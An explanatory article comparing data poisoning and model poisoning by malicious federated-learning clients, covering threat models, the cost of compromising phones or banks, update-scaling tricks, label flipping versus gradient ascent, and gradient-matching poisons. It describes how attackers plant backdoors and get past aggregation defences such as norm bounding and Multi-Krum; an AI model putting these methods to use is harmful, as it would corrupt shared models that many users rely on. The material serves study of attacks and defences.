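# Data Poisoning and Model Poisoning by Federated Learning Clients: What Each Attacker Can Do

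## How a federated client trains, and the two places an attacker can interfere

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, or *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the text people type on them is excellent for training a next-word predictor but also includes their passwords. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the products that use the method.

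Keeping the data on the clients protects it, but also prevents the server from checking it. A malicious client can therefore send back a change that damages the shared model. This is called *poisoning*.

Federations come in two very different sizes. A *cross-device* federation consists of consumer devices such as phones. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 of them in each training round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A *cross-silo* federation consists of two to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and most of them take part in every round. A single bad client probably matters in a federation of five hospitals but may not matter at all in one of a hundred million phones.

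### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, the algorithm McMahan and colleagues proposed, works in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server holds the global model $\theta_t$, a list of numbers called parameters (1,663,370 of them for one small image classifier in their experiments). The server samples some clients, perhaps phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and sends them $\theta_t$ and a training program.

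Client $k$ holds a dataset $D_k$ of $n_k$ examples. Its program copies $\theta_t$ into a working model $w$, splits the data into batches of $B$ examples, and for each batch $b$ nudges $w$ in the direction that most reduces the loss $\ell$, a measure of the model's error on that batch:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the nudge. One pass through all the batches is an epoch, and the client runs $E$ epochs, so it takes $E n_k / B$ steps in total. A client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 epochs takes 240 steps. Write $A$ for the whole program, with its settings for $\eta$, $E$ and $B$ built in. (Strictly, $A$ also depends on the random order of the batches, which makes no difference to the argument.) The trained local model is then $A(D_k, \theta_t)$, and the client's *update* is the difference between what it ends with and what it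 received:

$$\Delta_k = A(D_k, \theta_t) - \theta_t$$

The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the global model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_s \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by the round's clients, and $\eta_s$ is the server's learning rate. In the original version, the clients return whole models and the server averages them. This is equivalent to setting $\eta_s = 1$, because the averaging weights add up to one. After updating the model, the server samples a new set of clients and starts the next round.

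Nothing in $\Delta_k$ certifies that the client ran $A$, or on what data. It is a list of numbers that arrives over the network.

### Two attackers, one inside the other

An attacker can interfere with the input to $A$ or with its output. In *data poisoning*, the attacker replaces $D_k$ with a dataset $D'$ of its own choosing and changes nothing else. The device then does *honest training*, which means it runs the prescribed code unchanged, and sends $A(D', \theta_t) - \theta_t$. The textbook case is label flipping. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) gives an example in which malicious clients relabel all their handwritten 1s as 7s and then train honestly.

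In *model poisoning*, the attacker controls the training code or its output, so it can ignore the whole expression and send any vector $v$. Attacks that only alter the training code also count as model poisoning. For example, the attacker in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) trains on poisoned data, but it also chooses its own learning rate and number of epochs, and multiplies the result before sending it.

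That multiplication alone shows how much the extra freedom can be worth. Suppose $K$ clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, $\eta_s = 1$, and one attacker wants the next global model to be some model $X$. It sends $v = K(X - \theta_t)$. The server divides by $K$ when it averages, and gets

$$\theta_{t+1} = X + \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\text{honest } k} \Delta_k$$

Late in training, the honest updates are small or largely cancel out, so the new global model is very nearly $X$. A data poisoner cannot scale its update this way. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that when the attacker did not scale its update, averaging cancelled most of the backdoored model's contribution and the global model soon lost the rest.

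Model poisoning includes data poisoning. Call an update *reachable* if honest training can produce it from some permitted dataset (one with valid labels, pixel values in range, and so on). Every reachable update is a vector, and a model poisoner may send any vector:

$$\{A(D', \theta_t) - \theta_t : D' \text{ permitted}\} \subseteq \mathbb{R}^d$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. So with the same clients and the same knowledge, a model poisoner never does worse than a data poisoner, because it can always train honestly on bad data. This much is uncontroversial. Avent and colleagues call data poisoning a special case of the other attack, and *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes the reduction as trivial.

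The inclusion does not show how much more a model poisoner can do than a data poisoner. If data poisoning can produce updates close to every vector that an attacker would want to send, the two attackers are equals in practice. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal statement of this. The inclusion also compares the attackers client for client, and real attackers may not control the same number of clients. Avent and colleagues point out that many more devices may be open to data poisoning than to model poisoning, especially in cross-device federations, so the weaker attack may come from more clients.

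Papers do not always distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning by the attacker's access. *PCDM* (2026) assumes an attacker who can take over or impersonate whole clients but cannot influence local training. This is a little odd, because anyone who can impersonate a client can presumably send the server whatever they want. The restriction to data reflects the attack being studied more than what such an attacker could do.

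The names need care too. *Model poisoning* is the term in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), while *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) has *model update poisoning*. Theorists tend to write *Byzantine*, a word from distributed computing for a component that may output anything at all, or *gradient attack*. (If a client takes a single step on its full dataset, its update is just the gradient times $-\eta$, so "gradient" and "update" are close cousins.) All of these refer to nearly the same power, with some traps:

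- Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, allow only "plausible" gradients, those that some local model could have generated. Under one common choice of penalty in their setting that means every vector, and under another it means a ball of fixed radius. They also define a separate "model attack", in which the attacker fixes its local model and follows the protocol from there.
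- Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, use "Byzantine" for a goal, the general degradation of the model. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) the Byzantine clients are the ones that manipulate their updates directly.
- *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* files both data poisoning and model poisoning under "Byzantine attacks".

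### What the attacker wants, and how the server averages

An *untargeted attack* aims to lower the model's overall accuracy on ordinary inputs. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that even a loss of a few percentage points is useful to a competitor and hard to notice, because a company whose model reaches 80 percent accuracy cannot know that it could have reached 85.

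A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while accuracy on other inputs stays normal. The chosen inputs may carry an artificial mark, such as a small pattern of pixels, or share some natural property. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the model learns to classify all green cars as birds. They also note that backdoor and untargeted attacks can overlap, since a backdoor triggered by a feature that every input has is an untargeted attack.

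Whether either attack works depends heavily on the *aggregation rule*, the server's method of combining updates. Servers usually use the *plain average* described above. Chen and colleagues surveyed fourteen federated learning platforms and simulators and could list no security guarantee against poisoning for eleven of them.

*Norm bounding* limits the length of each update to $\tau$. Before averaging, the server multiplies any longer update by $\tau / \lVert \Delta_k \rVert$. This is designed to counter the scaling trick. *Trimmed mean* handles each parameter separately. If the server expects $c$ compromised clients in the round, it discards the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values for that parameter and averages the rest. *Multi-Krum* discards whole updates. It repeatedly selects the remaining update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, then averages the selected updates.

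These defences barely reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6 percent accuracy across 1,000 clients with each of the plain average, norm bounding and trimmed mean, and 86.2 percent with Multi-Krum. Plain Krum, which keeps only one update, reached 46.9 percent. However, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum need the server to see individual updates, which some federations prevent with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum.

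### Writing, reading and timing

A data-poisoning attacker has write access to the training data, while a model-poisoning attacker has write access to the update. Papers often change two other things along with write access.

*Read access* is the ability to see the current global model. An attacker who controls the training code on a device has it, because the server sends $\theta_t$ to every device it selects. An attacker who only plants bad photos in a phone's gallery does not. Using the finished product does not provide it either, since, as Shejwalkar and colleagues observe, the model that serves the user and the model in training are separate copies. Some published attacks also require read access to the honest clients' updates. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss its own deadline. *XFED*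 (2026) deliberately assumes a weaker attacker, which can alter its update freely but sees only its own data, its own code and the successive global models.

The other is *timing*. How often a client takes part is different from how often the attacker makes a decision, though the two are easy to confuse. In a cross-silo federation, a compromised client can usually act in every round. But if a server picks 1,000 phones out of 100 million in each of 1,000 rounds, a given phone has about a 1 percent chance of taking part even once. Chen and colleagues criticize many attacks for assuming that a client takes part in several rounds in a row. If the server samples a tenth of the clients each round, a particular client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in five specified rounds.

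An attacker who flips the labels on a phone acts once, but the phone sends a poisoned update every time the server selects it. These updates change from round to round without the attacker reading the model, because the client's code starts $A$ from the latest $\theta_t$. A model poisoner, by contrast, may attack in only one round. In *CRFL* (2021), the malicious clients train on clean data until an agreed round, when they all submit scaled-up backdoored updates.

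Shejwalkar and colleagues set out all three dimensions, with two options for each, and argue that only two of the eight combinations matter in practice. One is a data poisoner who cannot read the model and acts once, before training starts. The other is a model poisoner who reads the model and adapts throughout training. They rule out two combinations because a model poisoner can always read the model. Three more pair read access with a weaker form of attack, which they think nobody would choose after breaking into the device. The last combination is a data poisoner who adapts to a model they cannot read.

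Most of that is a sensible guess about what attackers would bother to do, but the three combinations they dismiss as poor choices are all possible, and an attacker may have to use at least one of them. If the server could verify that clients run genuine code, adaptive data poisoning would be the best option left to an attacker who could still see the model. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind that generates new poisoned samples from each successive global model. In *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), a single client sees each broadcast model, injects poisoned examples into its own data, and takes part only when the server samples it.

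Suppose a paper compares an attacker who flips labels once, without seeing the model, with one who inspects the model and writes a new update every round, and the second does five times the damage. Part of that difference comes from writing the update directly, and part comes from seeing the model and adapting to it. To measure how much an attacker loses by having to go through honest training, an experiment must give both attackers the same view of the model and the same number of chances to act.

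## What it takes to reach a client's data and what it takes to reach its code

Anyone who uses a phone can poison the data on it. If a keyboard app learns from what people type, an attacker can type the wrong thing over and over. If a photo app learns from its users' labels, the attacker can photograph cats and label them as dogs. A script that operates the app's ordinary screens can do this faster. The attacker never touches the app's code or memory, so the app still trains as designed, but on poisoned data.

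A phone can train on only a limited amount of poisoned data, because it has little processing power and must finish within a short round. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a data poisoner can use at most 100 times as much data as an average client. They estimate that an average client has 50 to 1,000 examples, so the limit is 5,000 to 100,000 examples per phone. An attacker could generate that much data with a script, but not by typing it by hand.

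In a cross-silo federation, someone can poison the data without being a client. A hospital's training data come from its patients and a bank's from its customers, so a customer can poison the bank's dataset by filing false information. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 50 such customers, either spread over 50 institutions or all at the same one. Staff at these institutions can inspect the records, which is not possible in a phone federation. They can delete wrong labels or exclude a customer who has supplied 100 times as much data as everyone else. To get past these checks, the attacker would need correctly labelled examples that still corrupt the training (*clean-label poisoning*), which Shejwalkar and colleagues leave to future work.

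Changing a client's code is harder than changing its data. A phone's operating system stops apps from altering one another, and normally stops the owner from altering them too. An attacker can bypass this protection by *rooting* the phone, which means taking administrator control of the operating system. Rooting other people's phones requires malware. A large set of infected devices that one attacker controls remotely is called a *botnet*. An attacker might instead corrupt a popular app, or a software library that many apps include, so that people install the malicious code with a routine update. The attacker might also work for the company that makes the app.

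### The cost argument

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that hardly anyone would go to this much trouble just to poison a model. (Two of the four authors were at Google, which runs Gboard. They presumably know the target well, and their employer would like it to be safe.)

They put the price of a phone at about $25, and the attacker must then root each one. Alternatively, the attacker can pay for access to an undetected botnet, or build a new one by compromising an app or library and exploiting unpatched security holes in phones. Buying access may be the easy option for some kinds of device. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, give the example of security cameras and wi-fi routers, which an attacker can buy already infected from botnet operators.

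The attacker's phones must then get past antimalware scanners and anti-abuse services such as Android's SafetyNet, which checks a device for signs of tampering. After that, the attacker has to update the malicious code for each new version of the app and keep reverse-engineering the server's training tasks, which change often. This work may require a skilled engineering team.

A team with this much control over so many phones could also steal passwords, commit advertising or bank fraud, or run ransomware, all of which make money. If it wanted the app to misbehave, it could change the app directly, without going through federated learning.

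Gboard has about a billion installations. Several published attacks assume that the attacker controls up to 25 percent of clients, which for Gboard would be 250 million phones, or $6.25 billion at $25 each. That is unrealistic, but 0.01 percent of clients is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million before the engineers' salaries. A government or a large company with a reason to attack could pay that.

The argument that other crimes are more profitable is persuasive for criminals who want money, but less so for attackers who want the model itself to fail. Changing the app directly affects only the phones that the attacker already controls, whereas a poisoned global model goes out to everybody. A company trying to make a competitor's model slightly worse would gain very little from making the keyboard app malfunction on 100,000 phones.

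They also argue that an insider who can compromise more than a tenth of all clients, such as an employee of the app's maker, can probably take over the server too, and so has no need to pose as a client. That seems right for many employees but not for a corrupted library. A library inside the app runs with the app's permissions on every phone that installs the update, but its author gets no access to the server. This looks like the most worrying route to a large share of clients, and the cost argument does little to rule it out.

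### Where 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent come from

Shejwalkar and colleagues put the share of clients an attacker can compromise in practice at most at about 0.1 percent for data poisoning and about 0.01 percent for model poisoning. Much of their paper's reassuring conclusion depends on these limits, since at these levels simple defences kept the loss of accuracy to about one percentage point or less.

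Both ceilings are informed opinion, not measurements of real compromises. The paper cites a survey of the field and a document from a workshop on federated learning that Google held in 2020, and it describes the workshop document as discussion among experts. The survey lists as an open question what fraction of clients an attacker can reasonably be assumed to control. The opinion may well be good, because people who run a service with a billion users see a lot of abuse.

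For these ceilings, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service already has adequate protection against common attacks, including *Sybil attacks*, in which one attacker registers many identities. If an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, they say, the provider should fix that before deploying federated learning. The advice is sensible, but the assumption means that the ceilings apply to well-defended services and are little guide to others.

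The tenfold gap between the two ceilings has even less evidence behind it. The costs above are all for model poisoning. The paper gives none for data poisoning, which at 0.1 percent of an app like Gboard means feeding bad data to a million phones. An attacker who buys the phones pays $25 for each one under either attack, so choosing data poisoning saves only the cost of rooting them and hiring engineers. An attacker who uses other people's phones still has to get the data onto them, perhaps through an app with permission to save photos, or by persuading a million people to type bad text. The ten-to-one ratio could be about right, or badly wrong in either direction. Comparing the two attacks at these ceilings implicitly weighs ten data-poisoning clients against each model-poisoning one.

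Stating the ceilings as percentages is also odd, because the cost of a botnet depends on how many devices it contains. The paper applies the same percentages to cross-device federations of a thousand to ten billion clients. In a federation of 1,000 clients, 0.01 percent is a tenth of a client, so one person with one rooted phone exceeds the ceiling tenfold. In a federation of 10,000, an attacker could buy enough phones to make up 20 percent of the clients for a little over $60,000. The ceilings make sense for Gboard but become less plausible as the federation shrinks.

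### Seeing the model while changing only the data

Shejwalkar and colleagues use the same reasoning about cost to narrow their eight threat models to two: a data poisoner who acts once and never sees the model, and an adaptive model poisoner who does see it. (The paper labels these T4 and T5, but its text and table assign the labels in opposite ways.) The most interesting case they drop is an attacker who can read the current model but change only the data.

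They give two reasons. First, the server sends the newest model only to the clients it selects, so an attacker who wants to see it in most rounds must control a lot of phones. Second, an attacker who has broken into that many phones would do better to write the updates directly than to poison the data.

The number of phones depends on the size of the rounds. If the attacker controls a fraction $f$ of a large population and the server samples $n$ clients at random, the chance that at least one of the attacker's phones receives the model is

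$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With $f$ at 0.01 percent and rounds of 50 clients, the largest in the paper's cross-device experiments, the attacker has a 0.5 percent chance of seeing the model in a given round. With rounds of 5,000 clients, the upper end of what production systems use, the chance is 39 percent, and it rises to over 99 percent if $f$ is 0.1 percent. So in a large production federation, an attacker who stays within the paper's ceilings could see the model fairly often.

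The other reason is harder to counter, but it assumes that anyone who can read the model can also change the code, which is not always true. Suppose a hospital's data manager can edit the patient records and open each new global model, but a different team runs the training on a machine the data manager cannot access. The data manager can read the model but can only poison data. Phone owners are in the same position if the server checks their code but does not hide the model. A hospital also doesn't usually have to wait for the server to select it, and the argument about needing many phones applies only to cross-device federations.

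An attacker could also combine the two kinds of access by rooting a few phones to read the model and using it to choose the data for thousands of others. With only a few rooted phones, the attacker's copy of the model would be out of date most of the time. An old copy might be good enough late in training, when the model changes slowly.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also exclude the attacker who poisons data repeatedly without seeing the model, arguing that this attacker has nothing to adapt to. This is nearly right, but a keyboard app user can still notice which words the released version suggests and change what they type next, although they might have to wait weeks for the next release.

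Ignoring the attacker who reads the model and changes only data is therefore reasonable for a phone federation that does not check its clients' code. It seems like a mistake for a federation of hospitals or banks, where a dishonest employee fits that description fairly well.

### When the attacker owns the client

The argument about how hard each attack is applies to an attacker who has to get into somebody else's device. Raj P V and colleagues instead include malicious participants in their list of what adversaries in different roles can do. Such a participant can replace its own update, observe the global model and control local training, including the loss function, learning rate and batch size. They treat control of the code as part of participating.

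People can root their own phones without breaking into anything, and the $25 price is for doing this, though they still have to get past the checks for tampering. This does not change much, because each owner is a single client. An attacker who wants 100,000 clients needs either a lot of money or other people's phones, which the attacker would have to break into.

In a cross-silo federation, by contrast, a participating bank runs the client software on its own servers, under its own administrators. If the federation uses an open-source framework, such as FATE from the Chinese bank WeBank, the bank can read and edit the training code. In a federation of five banks, one dishonest bank makes up 20 percent of the clients.

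Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in cross-silo federations, and test only data poisoning there. They argue that the members are bound by contracts and have professionals maintaining their systems. A model poisoner has to keep attacking throughout training, so an intruder would need to stay inside a bank's systems for a long time. They contrast this with the big password thefts, which were quick and only copied information. For members to carry out the attack themselves, several would have to collude in breach of contract, or one would have to hack the others and risk prosecution.

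This is a good answer to whether an outsider could take over several banks, but it does not address a single bank that alters its own update, which requires no accomplices or hacking. The contract still binds that bank, but a contract deters people only if they expect someone to notice the breach. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe elsewhere in the same paper that, for detection, a deliberate untargeted attack is no different from a client malfunction, so the bank could blame its altered update on a bug.

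A better reason to expect good behaviour is that members join because they want the model. A bank that poisons the shared model also spoils its own copy, unless it quietly trains a clean one. But members may be competitors, and a rogue administrator inside an honest bank may not care about the model. The paper moves from "practically unlikely" to "impractical" within a single sentence. "Practically unlikely" fairly describes the risk from a single dishonest member, but "impractical" is too strong because the attack is easy to carry out.

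### What recent attack papers assume, and what has happened

Recent attack papers differ in how much access they give the attacker. *FedPoisonTTP* and *PCDM* give access only to the training data, while *XFED* also gives access to the training code.

*XFED* accepts half of the cost argument, that coordinating a huge botnet is expensive and easy to detect, so its malicious clients never communicate with each other or with a central controller. The attacker must still compromise those clients, which by default make up 20 percent of all clients in the paper's experiments. By *XFED*'s own calculation, an attack at that level on a federation of a million clients needs about 200,000 compromised devices. The paper suggests that an attacker could get them through malware, vulnerable apps or tampered software updates, and it sketches such an attack on a service like Gboard, but it calls the scenario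 hypothetical.

Most of *XFED*'s experiments simulate cross-silo federations, where compromising 20 percent of clients is even harder to justify. In its CIFAR-10 test with 50 clients, that would mean ten compromised organisations. The paper dismisses colluding attackers in this setting partly because breaching several secure networks is extremely difficult, but breaching them is just as difficult for attackers who don't collude.

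Chen and colleagues agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues that compromising a large fraction of clients costs too much to be plausible. They also point out how much random selection hurts the attacker. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients in each round, an attacker has to control about 71 of the 100 to have at least four selected 99 percent of the time. Yet their own experiments use 1 to 10 percent malicious clients, which is 100 to 1,000 times the ceiling for model poisoning. This probably has more to do with the size of the simulation than with any disagreement, since the smallest possible attack on 100 clients uses one client, or 1 percent.

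The assumptions look like this when applied to an app with a billion users:

| Source | Compromised fraction | Phones | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, model poisoning | up to 0.01% | 100,000 | a survey and expert discussion |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, data poisoning | up to 0.1% | 1 million | a survey and expert discussion |
| Mozaffari and colleagues, real devices in well-protected apps | under 1% | under 10 million | a summary of earlier attack research |
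| Chen and colleagues | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 million | the cost of large botnets |
| *XFED* | 20% | 200 million | what earlier attacks needed in order to work |

(Mozaffari and colleagues also describe research that assumes more than 10 percent, but there the attacker invents fake clients instead of breaking into real ones, which is a cheaper way to submit arbitrary updates wherever the platform allows it.)

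The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 2,000, and none of the figures comes from counting compromised clients in a real federation. The 20 percent figure is the amount of control that published attacks needed, not an estimate of how much attackers can gain.

Neither side argues from a documented attack on a deployed federation, which would help to settle the matter. *XFED* cites three pieces of malware: Triada, which rooted phones; Stuxnet, which targeted industrial control systems; and Joker, which stole data through malicious apps. They show that attackers can run hidden code on other people's machines. Stuxnet also sabotaged the equipment it reached, which counts against the idea that intruders in well-run organisations only copy information. But *XFED* does not suggest that any of the three interfered with federated learning. The incidents that Shejwalkar and colleagues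 cite are password leaks and Facebook's removal of 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. Chen and colleagues' experiments are simulations, although their paper's title includes "in the Wild".

This is little reassurance, because a small loss of accuracy is hard to notice. Data poisoning would be especially hard to document, because investigators who obtained one of the phones would find only genuine software and some oddly labelled photographs.

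## Which updates poisoned data can produce

A data poisoner chooses the dataset, and the client's program turns it into an update. If the program takes $S$ steps, and $g_s$ is the gradient of the loss on the batch at step $s$, the update is

$$\Delta = -\eta \sum_{s=1}^{S} g_s$$

A data poisoner can influence the update only through the gradients computed on its data, so it can't freely choose the update's length and direction as a model poisoner can. It also can't adapt the update to the current round unless it sees the model and rewrites the data before that round's training starts.

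### How long an update can be

A sum of $S$ vectors is at most $S$ times as long as the longest of them. So if $G$ is the length of the largest batch gradient the client meets during training,

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \eta \, S \, G, \qquad S = \frac{E \, |D'|}{B}$$

The server sets $\eta$, $E$ and $B$, so the attacker can lengthen the update only by finding examples with larger gradients or by supplying more examples.

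Shejwalkar and colleagues ran many of their experiments on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. They split it among 34,000 simulated clients, which gives each client about 20 images. The clients train for 5 epochs in batches of 10, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1. A client with 20 images has two batches per epoch and takes 10 steps, so its update can be at most $0.1 \times 10 \times G = G$ long. A client with 2,000 poisoned images, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical, takes 1,000 steps, and its limit is $100G$. (The learning rate falls to about 0.008 by the last of the 500 rounds, which shrinks both limits by a factor of twelve.)

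The attacker can do this with fewer than 2,000 genuine images. Shejwalkar and colleagues pool the images from all the compromised clients, flip the labels, and create more images by adding random noise. On FEMNIST, the update grew steadily longer as they added flipped data, and the resulting model's loss grew too.

More data may also give a client more weight in the average, if the server weights clients by their number of examples. In a round with 49 honest clients of 20 images each, a client with 2,000 images would get 67 percent of the total weight, compared with 2 percent if all clients counted equally.

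Capping dataset size therefore limits the strength of a data poisoning attack, and Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend a cap as a low-overhead defence. The server can write the cap into the training program, for example by letting each client use at most 200 examples per round. A data poisoner runs that program unchanged, so it is subject to the cap, but a model poisoner can ignore it. When the server uses the plain average, the model poisoner in Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments multiplies its update by a huge constant, such as $10^{20}$, which a data poisoner could not match with all the photographs a phone can hold.

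Longer updates are not always better for the attacker, however. In the FEMNIST tests, Multi-Krum, which favours updates close to the others, rejected most poisoned updates once the attacker used even slightly more data than an average client, but accepted most of them when the attacker used only about 10 images. Against this rule, Shejwalkar and colleagues' data poisoner tries datasets between half and three times the average size and keeps whichever does the most damage. A data poisoner therefore has some crude control over the length of its update, but changing the length also changes the direction.

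The bound depends on $G$, which can be hard to limit. In a simple linear classifier, the gradient can't be much larger than the input, and pixel values have a maximum. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the current weights, so an attack that makes the weights larger may also make the next gradients larger. Unless the training program clips large gradients, the server can't calculate a maximum $G$ for such a network in advance.

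### A worked example: flipping a label or climbing the loss

The bound is an upper limit on the effect of a larger dataset. In real training, the effect is usually much smaller, because gradients shrink as the model fits the client's data. Logistic regression, which predicts one of two labels, is an example that needs very little algebra.

The model computes a score $z = w \cdot x$ from its weights $w$ and an example's features $x$ and converts it into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ that the label is 1. The gradient of the loss on that example is $(p - y)x$, where $y$ is the label in the dataset.

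Take an example whose true label is 1. A data poisoner changes the label to 0, and the program then descends the loss as usual:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, (p - 0) \, x = w - \eta \, p \, x$$

A model poisoner can leave the label alone and change a minus sign in the program to a plus, so that the client climbs the loss (*gradient ascent*):

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \, (p - 1) \, x = w - \eta \, (1 - p) \, x$$

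Both attacks push the weights in the direction $-x$, which makes the model less likely to give the true label. They differ in how hard they push. In multiples of $\eta \lVert x \rVert$, the step lengths are:

| Predicted probability of the true label | Flipped label | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A flipped label produces an update 99 times as large as gradient ascent does when the model is confidently right, and 1/99 as large when it is confidently wrong.

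With a learning rate of 0.1 and an $x$ of length 1, repeated training on the flipped label lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.5 in 56 steps, but then needs more than 1,000 further steps to reach 0.01. Ascent needs about 1,030 steps to lower $p$ from 0.99 to 0.5 and only 56 more to reach 0.01. The two attacks reach 0.01 at almost the same time, but by then each flipped-label step barely changes the score, while each ascent step changes it by close to the maximum amount and will continue to do so. After 10,000 steps, the flipped label has lowered the score from 4.6 to about −7, and ascent has lowered it to about −900.

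The same numbers show that the length bound can be loose. Suppose all of a client's data are copies of this one example. Ten steps with the flipped label change the weights by 0.98, close to the limit of 1. With a hundred times as much data, the client takes a thousand steps and the limit rises to 100, but the weights change by only 9.1, about nine times as much as before.

The stall limits how far one client can push the model in one round, but it matters less in a federation than it would for a client training alone. Between the attacker's turns, honest clients pull $p$ back up towards 0.99, so the flipped label has a strong effect again at the start of the next round. Ascent's slow start hardly matters to a model poisoner, who can rescale the update before sending it. Shejwalkar and colleagues' strongest model-poisoning attack works roughly this way. The client uses gradient ascent to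 increase the loss on some normal data, then scales the update to whatever length the server's aggregation rule allows.

A strong flipped label can also stand out. At $p = 0.99$, the honest gradient is $-0.01x$ and the poisoned one is $0.99x$, which points in the opposite direction and is 99 times as long. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) predicts that when the attacker knows the model and the training data, untargeted poisoning in general produces gradients that point opposite to the clean ones and are much longer.

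### Directions that data can't reach

Honest training also restricts the direction of an update. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. Many neural networks contain many units that compute $\max(0, z)$. If such a unit outputs zero for every permitted input, the weights feeding into it have zero gradient on any dataset, so poisoned data cannot change them directly. A model poisoner can set the corresponding entries of its update to any value.

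For a linear classifier with several classes, the restriction has an exact form. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, write out the gradient for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to $C$ classes. For one example, the gradient with respect to the weights of class $j$ is

$$(p_j - T_j) \, x$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$, and $T_j$ is 1 for the class named by the label and 0 for the others.

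So the data change each class's weights only along combinations of the client's own images. An attacker who can change labels but not images can change only the coefficients in those combinations. With a single step on the whole dataset, each labelling gives at most one update, so the number of possible updates is finite. For 20 FEMNIST images and 62 classes, there are $62^{20}$ labellings, or about $10^{36}$, and every resulting update combines the same 20 images.

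The formula also shows that flipping a label and ascending the loss have different effects when there are more than two classes. Training on a wrong label pushes the model towards that class, while ascending the loss on the true label pushes it towards all the wrong classes, in proportion to their current probabilities. However, the data poisoner can choose the wrong class, and the push towards class $c$ has strength $1 - p_c$, so it is strongest for the class with the lowest predicted probability. One version of Shejwalkar and colleagues' label-flipping attack picks that class for each example, using a substitute model that the attacker trains.

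Some updates that poisoned data can't produce would be useless to an attacker anyway. The probabilities $p_j$ add up to 1, as do the entries $T_j$, so the differences $p_j - T_j$ add up to zero. In softmax regression with plain gradient steps, this means no dataset can move the weights of all the classes by the same vector. A model poisoner can send such an update but gains nothing from it, because it changes every class's score equally and leaves the predictions the same. Showing that poisoned data can't reach most vectors is therefore easy and not very informative. It is more useful to test whether the data can get close to the vectors that do damage.

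### Working back from a gradient to the data

One way to run that test is to pick a malicious gradient first and then search for data that produce it.

The first searches of this kind tried to optimise the poison for its effect on the fully trained model. This takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to work out how each pixel affects the result of the whole training run. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) reduces the computation by running the learning procedure in reverse while computing the derivatives. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a finding that the method still takes about ten days to make poison for part of MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, and that the poison is ineffective.

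Matching gradients takes much less computation. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, used it to make a network misclassify one chosen image. They slightly altered a few training images so that their combined gradient pointed the same way as the gradient of the chosen image with a wrong label, and normal training on the altered images then taught the network that label. Changing 0.1 percent of the images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by less than 8 brightness levels per pixel value was enough to compromise a standard network trained from scratch. They matched only the direction of the gradient, because gradient lengths vary so much during training that matching them at every stage is infeasible.

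In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tried to destroy the network's general accuracy, which Geiping and colleagues had left alone. Their method, *gradient inversion*, comes from privacy research, where an eavesdropper recovers a client's private photo by adjusting the pixels of a made-up image until its gradient matches the one the client sent. A matching image must exist in that case, because a real photo produced the gradient. When the method is used for poisoning, the gradient to match is a malicious one computed from a formula, and there may be no image that produces it.

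At each training step, the attacker computes a malicious gradient from its own spare data. It then adjusts the pixels of its poisoned images to make their average gradient as close as possible to the malicious one, resets any pixel value that leaves the valid range, and adds the images to the batch.

A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ pixel values, while the small convolutional network in the experiments has 1.6 million parameters, or about 520 for every pixel value, so a single image can't produce every possible gradient. A client with 2,000 images controls 6.1 million pixel values, more than the network has parameters. That still doesn't guarantee that the client can match a given gradient, because the network's response to the pixels is not linear and the pixel values have limits.

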